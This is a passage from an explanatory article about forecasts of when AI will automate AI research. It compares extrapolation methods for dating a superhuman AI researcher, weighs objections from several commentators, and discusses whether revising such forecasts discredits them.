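| Extend staff's own estimates of labour uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing research speed-up from each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
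| Use Tom Davidson's simple model of the research loop | Sometime in 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's runs that reach 1.7x in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The first method is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model. It gives two dates because the authors ran it with and without uncertainty in its settings. It assumes that AI progress continues at its recent pace, with no further boost from automation. The extrapolations of labour uplift and automation levels also leave out that boost, so all three methods could give dates that are too late. The labour uplift date could also be too early, because staff may exaggerate the uplift.

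The fourth method gives two dates, depending on what is assumed about past automation. If staff's reports of labour uplift are accurate, SAR arrives in December 2027. If there was no meaningful automation a year ago, the whole speed-up happened within 12 months, so growth has been steeper and the date is July. Davidson's model gives superintelligence in about a year, but only if better software can sustain an intelligence explosion without more chips.

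The earliest date, February 2027, came from discarding nearly every run. With Kokotajlo's settings, the few runs left are those in which AI is already unusually capable. In the typical one, AI's research taste matched that of a median human researcher by September 2026. The authors also tried requiring runs to match an estimated speed-up of 1.2x in May. This single extra data point led to later dates, because the remaining runs had reached 1.7x more gradually.

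Five of the six methods point to 2027, but much of their evidence is the same year or so of data from Anthropic. If Anthropic's recent acceleration turns out to be temporary, most of these forecasts will be too early.

### Where the model went wrong

Lifland and colleagues varied the model's settings and structure to see what would have predicted the result, but reached no strong conclusion. Their first candidate concerns coding by AI close to the Automated Coder level.

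Two of their other findings are consistent with the model having underestimated how much gains in capability speed up research. They inferred that each additional ECI point had recently multiplied the research speed-up by a larger factor than earlier points had. In the surviving runs, the AI also had much better research taste than usual. If either result is right, Anthropic's AI had become more useful for research than its general capability score suggested.

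In August, early results from an evaluation by P-Zero Research put Claude Opus 5 level with human experts in research taste, on tasks with checkable answers. Halstead noted that the project was not using research taste to predict when coding would be automated. Lifland slightly raised his estimate of how fast AI's research taste improves. Kokotajlo's estimate was already higher, and he left it unchanged.

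### Objections to the November forecast

The most damaging objection is to attributing 80% of the acceleration to AI. In November 2026, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running thread, pointed out that OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to be the reason. Many people attribute that change to large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024 but sped up by about the same factor in late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic got the same benefit a year later.

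If that explanation reduced AI's share from 80% to 20%, the acceleration due to AI would be 1 + 0.9 × 0.2, or about 1.2x, and the authors would have had little reason to change their forecasts. It would also help explain why METR found only a 1.4x speed-up when it included models from all developers. However, METR's interviews and unpublished evidence led it to credit AI with most of the current acceleration, though not with most of what happened in late 2025. In 2027, a late benefit from reinforcement learning should leave Anthropic on a steady, faster trend, while a loop driven by AI research should make the trend steeper again.

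In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) repeated the argument that more compute for experiments may explain much of the acceleration. The 44% share from his earlier calculation implies that AI speeds up progress by about 1.4x, which would put Anthropic roughly on AI 2027's schedule or somewhat behind it, instead of five months ahead.

Tadepalli's other objection applies even if METR is completely right. METR studied the automation of AI research, but TED-AI has to match top experts at virtually everything. METR's assessment contains no evidence against a common argument for long timelines, which is that this last step requires data from outside AI research that a faster lab cannot simply produce.

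This is a serious problem for the forecast of TED-AI, which assumes that TED-AI arrives very soon after SAR. If an author gives SAR a 70% chance of arriving in 2027 and TED-AI a 50% chance, then TED-AI must follow within the same year in about 71% of the cases where SAR arrives. Even if the chance of TED-AI is only 35%, it must follow in half of them. An automated researcher might well find ways to learn law or medicine with little data, but the authors' evidence that this would happen so quickly comes from their model, not from METR's observations.

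Naam objected that the 80% time horizon on the AI 2027 curve is 111 times the figure in OpenAI's internal data and 114 times Google's. This gap is stronger evidence against a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027 than against the 1.7x speedup. A company still needs human researchers if its AI needs help with most jobs that take a day, but its research could still speed up a great deal if those researchers handed many short tasks to the AI.

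In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the direction of the authors' revisions but put the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Without a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to SAR existed by the end of 2028. He worried that some people were now treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He also thought many of the revisions made up for earlier failures to take Anthropic and OpenAI at their word, and should have come months before.

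### Does changing the forecast discredit it?

Kokotajlo moved his dates later throughout 2025 and earlier throughout 2026. A great deal of evidence arrived in those two years, so some revision was warranted, and the pattern of the changes is a better test than their number. If people can predict which way a forecaster will move next, the forecaster should already have moved. Slow adjustment would produce long runs in one direction, so the pattern supports Mowshowitz's complaint. But there were only a few revisions each way, and good forecasters sometimes have several surprises of the same kind in a row.

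The medians also don't show how unsure the authors were. In August, Lifland gave an Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after October 2070. His November forecast was therefore near the early end of what he had already considered possible. Kokotajlo's range was much narrower, with a 10% chance of arrival by January 2027 and a 10% chance of arrival after April 2030.
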